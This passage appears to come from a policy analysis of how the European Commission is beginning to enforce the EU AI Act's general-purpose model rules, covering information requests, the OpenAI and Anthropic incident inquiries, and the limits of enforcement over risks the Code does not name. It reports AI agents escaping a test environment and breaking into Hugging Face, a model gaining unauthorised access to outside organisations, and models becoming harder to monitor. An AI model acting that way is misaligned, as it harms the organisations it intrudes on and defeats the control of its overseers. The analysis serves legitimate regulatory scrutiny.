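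The first information requests followed in the same month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

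One of the two sets went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it covered how these developers protected models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

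Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. These may have covered how the companies chose which risks to assess, but the subjects Virkkunen described are mostly about security, testing and monitoring, and none is an unlisted risk.

Article 91 requires providers to supply the requested information, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

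The Commission then focused on incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report and adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

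On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* in Diário de Notícias. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

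The question about risk assessment comes closest to Article 55(1)(b), but it arose from cyberattacks and loss of control, both of which the Code names. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also told journalists in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later. This suggests that "investigating" in the October reports meant gathering information, not formal proceedings towards a fine.

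The two companies may contest whether the Act applies at all. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This dispute could matter for concentration of power, since a company might misuse a powerful model it had never released. If the Act applied only after such a model affected the market, the AI Office might be too late to prevent the harm.

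The Commission has given some signs that it does not regard the Code's four named risks as a complete list. When it announced the start of enforcement on 31 July 2026, it named those four among the systemic risks that the rules cover, according to Fortune (2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reporting on a Commission briefing the same day, also listed "threats to basic rights" among the risks. These reports are useful evidence of how the Commission presents the law, but they do not amount to a decision that a particular provider should have assessed discrimination.

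### Why a case over an unlisted risk is unlikely for now

The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so it is more likely to check whether a signatory ran the open search than whether it reached the right answer. Birch is therefore much more exposed to enforcement than Alder, even though both left out the same risk.

The Guidelines also describe a staged approach to enforcement, and the Act lets the AI Office talk to a provider before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. A provider that had not assessed the risk of discrimination could agree to do so at any of these stages. The Commission might then get what it wanted without a formal decision, and the public might never learn about the dispute.

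Evidence is a larger obstacle. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can now request access under Article 92, and etailment reports that it is building secure environments to test models itself. But it still has to know what to test for. Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission can miss even a break-in at another company, so it can easily miss a gradual increase in depression or a small bias in hiring.

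Uuk describes a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders from autumn 2026. In it, The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They are mainly concerned with cyberattacks and loss of control, but self-declaration is an even greater problem for risks the Code does not name, because the provider also decides whether there is anything to declare.

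The Commission's priorities and the many recent incidents also give the AI Office little reason to begin with the most disputed part of the definition. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, and warned that biological weapons and terrorist use could become more serious later, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A case over discrimination would be legally risky as well, because a defeat could establish the narrow reading for every provider.

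A serious incident or a well-documented complaint could change this. Harms outside the four have also drawn some official interest. On 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or emotional support) as a possible subject for its future work, Uuk reports. That work could produce evidence on mental health, although the Forum only advises.

The Commission is evidently willing to treat a poor risk assessment as an infringement in itself under the Digital Services Act. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to meet its duties to assess systemic risks from illegal products, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) describes a preliminary finding on 3 December in which the Commission accused Meta of inadequately assessing the risk of scam advertisements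 on Facebook and Instagram. These cases are easier in one respect than a case over a risk the Code does not name, because the Digital Services Act lists the main types of systemic risk, including the spread of illegal content.

Investigations also take a long time. The Commission opened the Meta investigation in April 2024 and needed more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. At that speed, a case opened in December 2026 over an unlisted AI risk would reach preliminary findings in summer 2029, by which time the AI Office should have reviewed the Code at least once.
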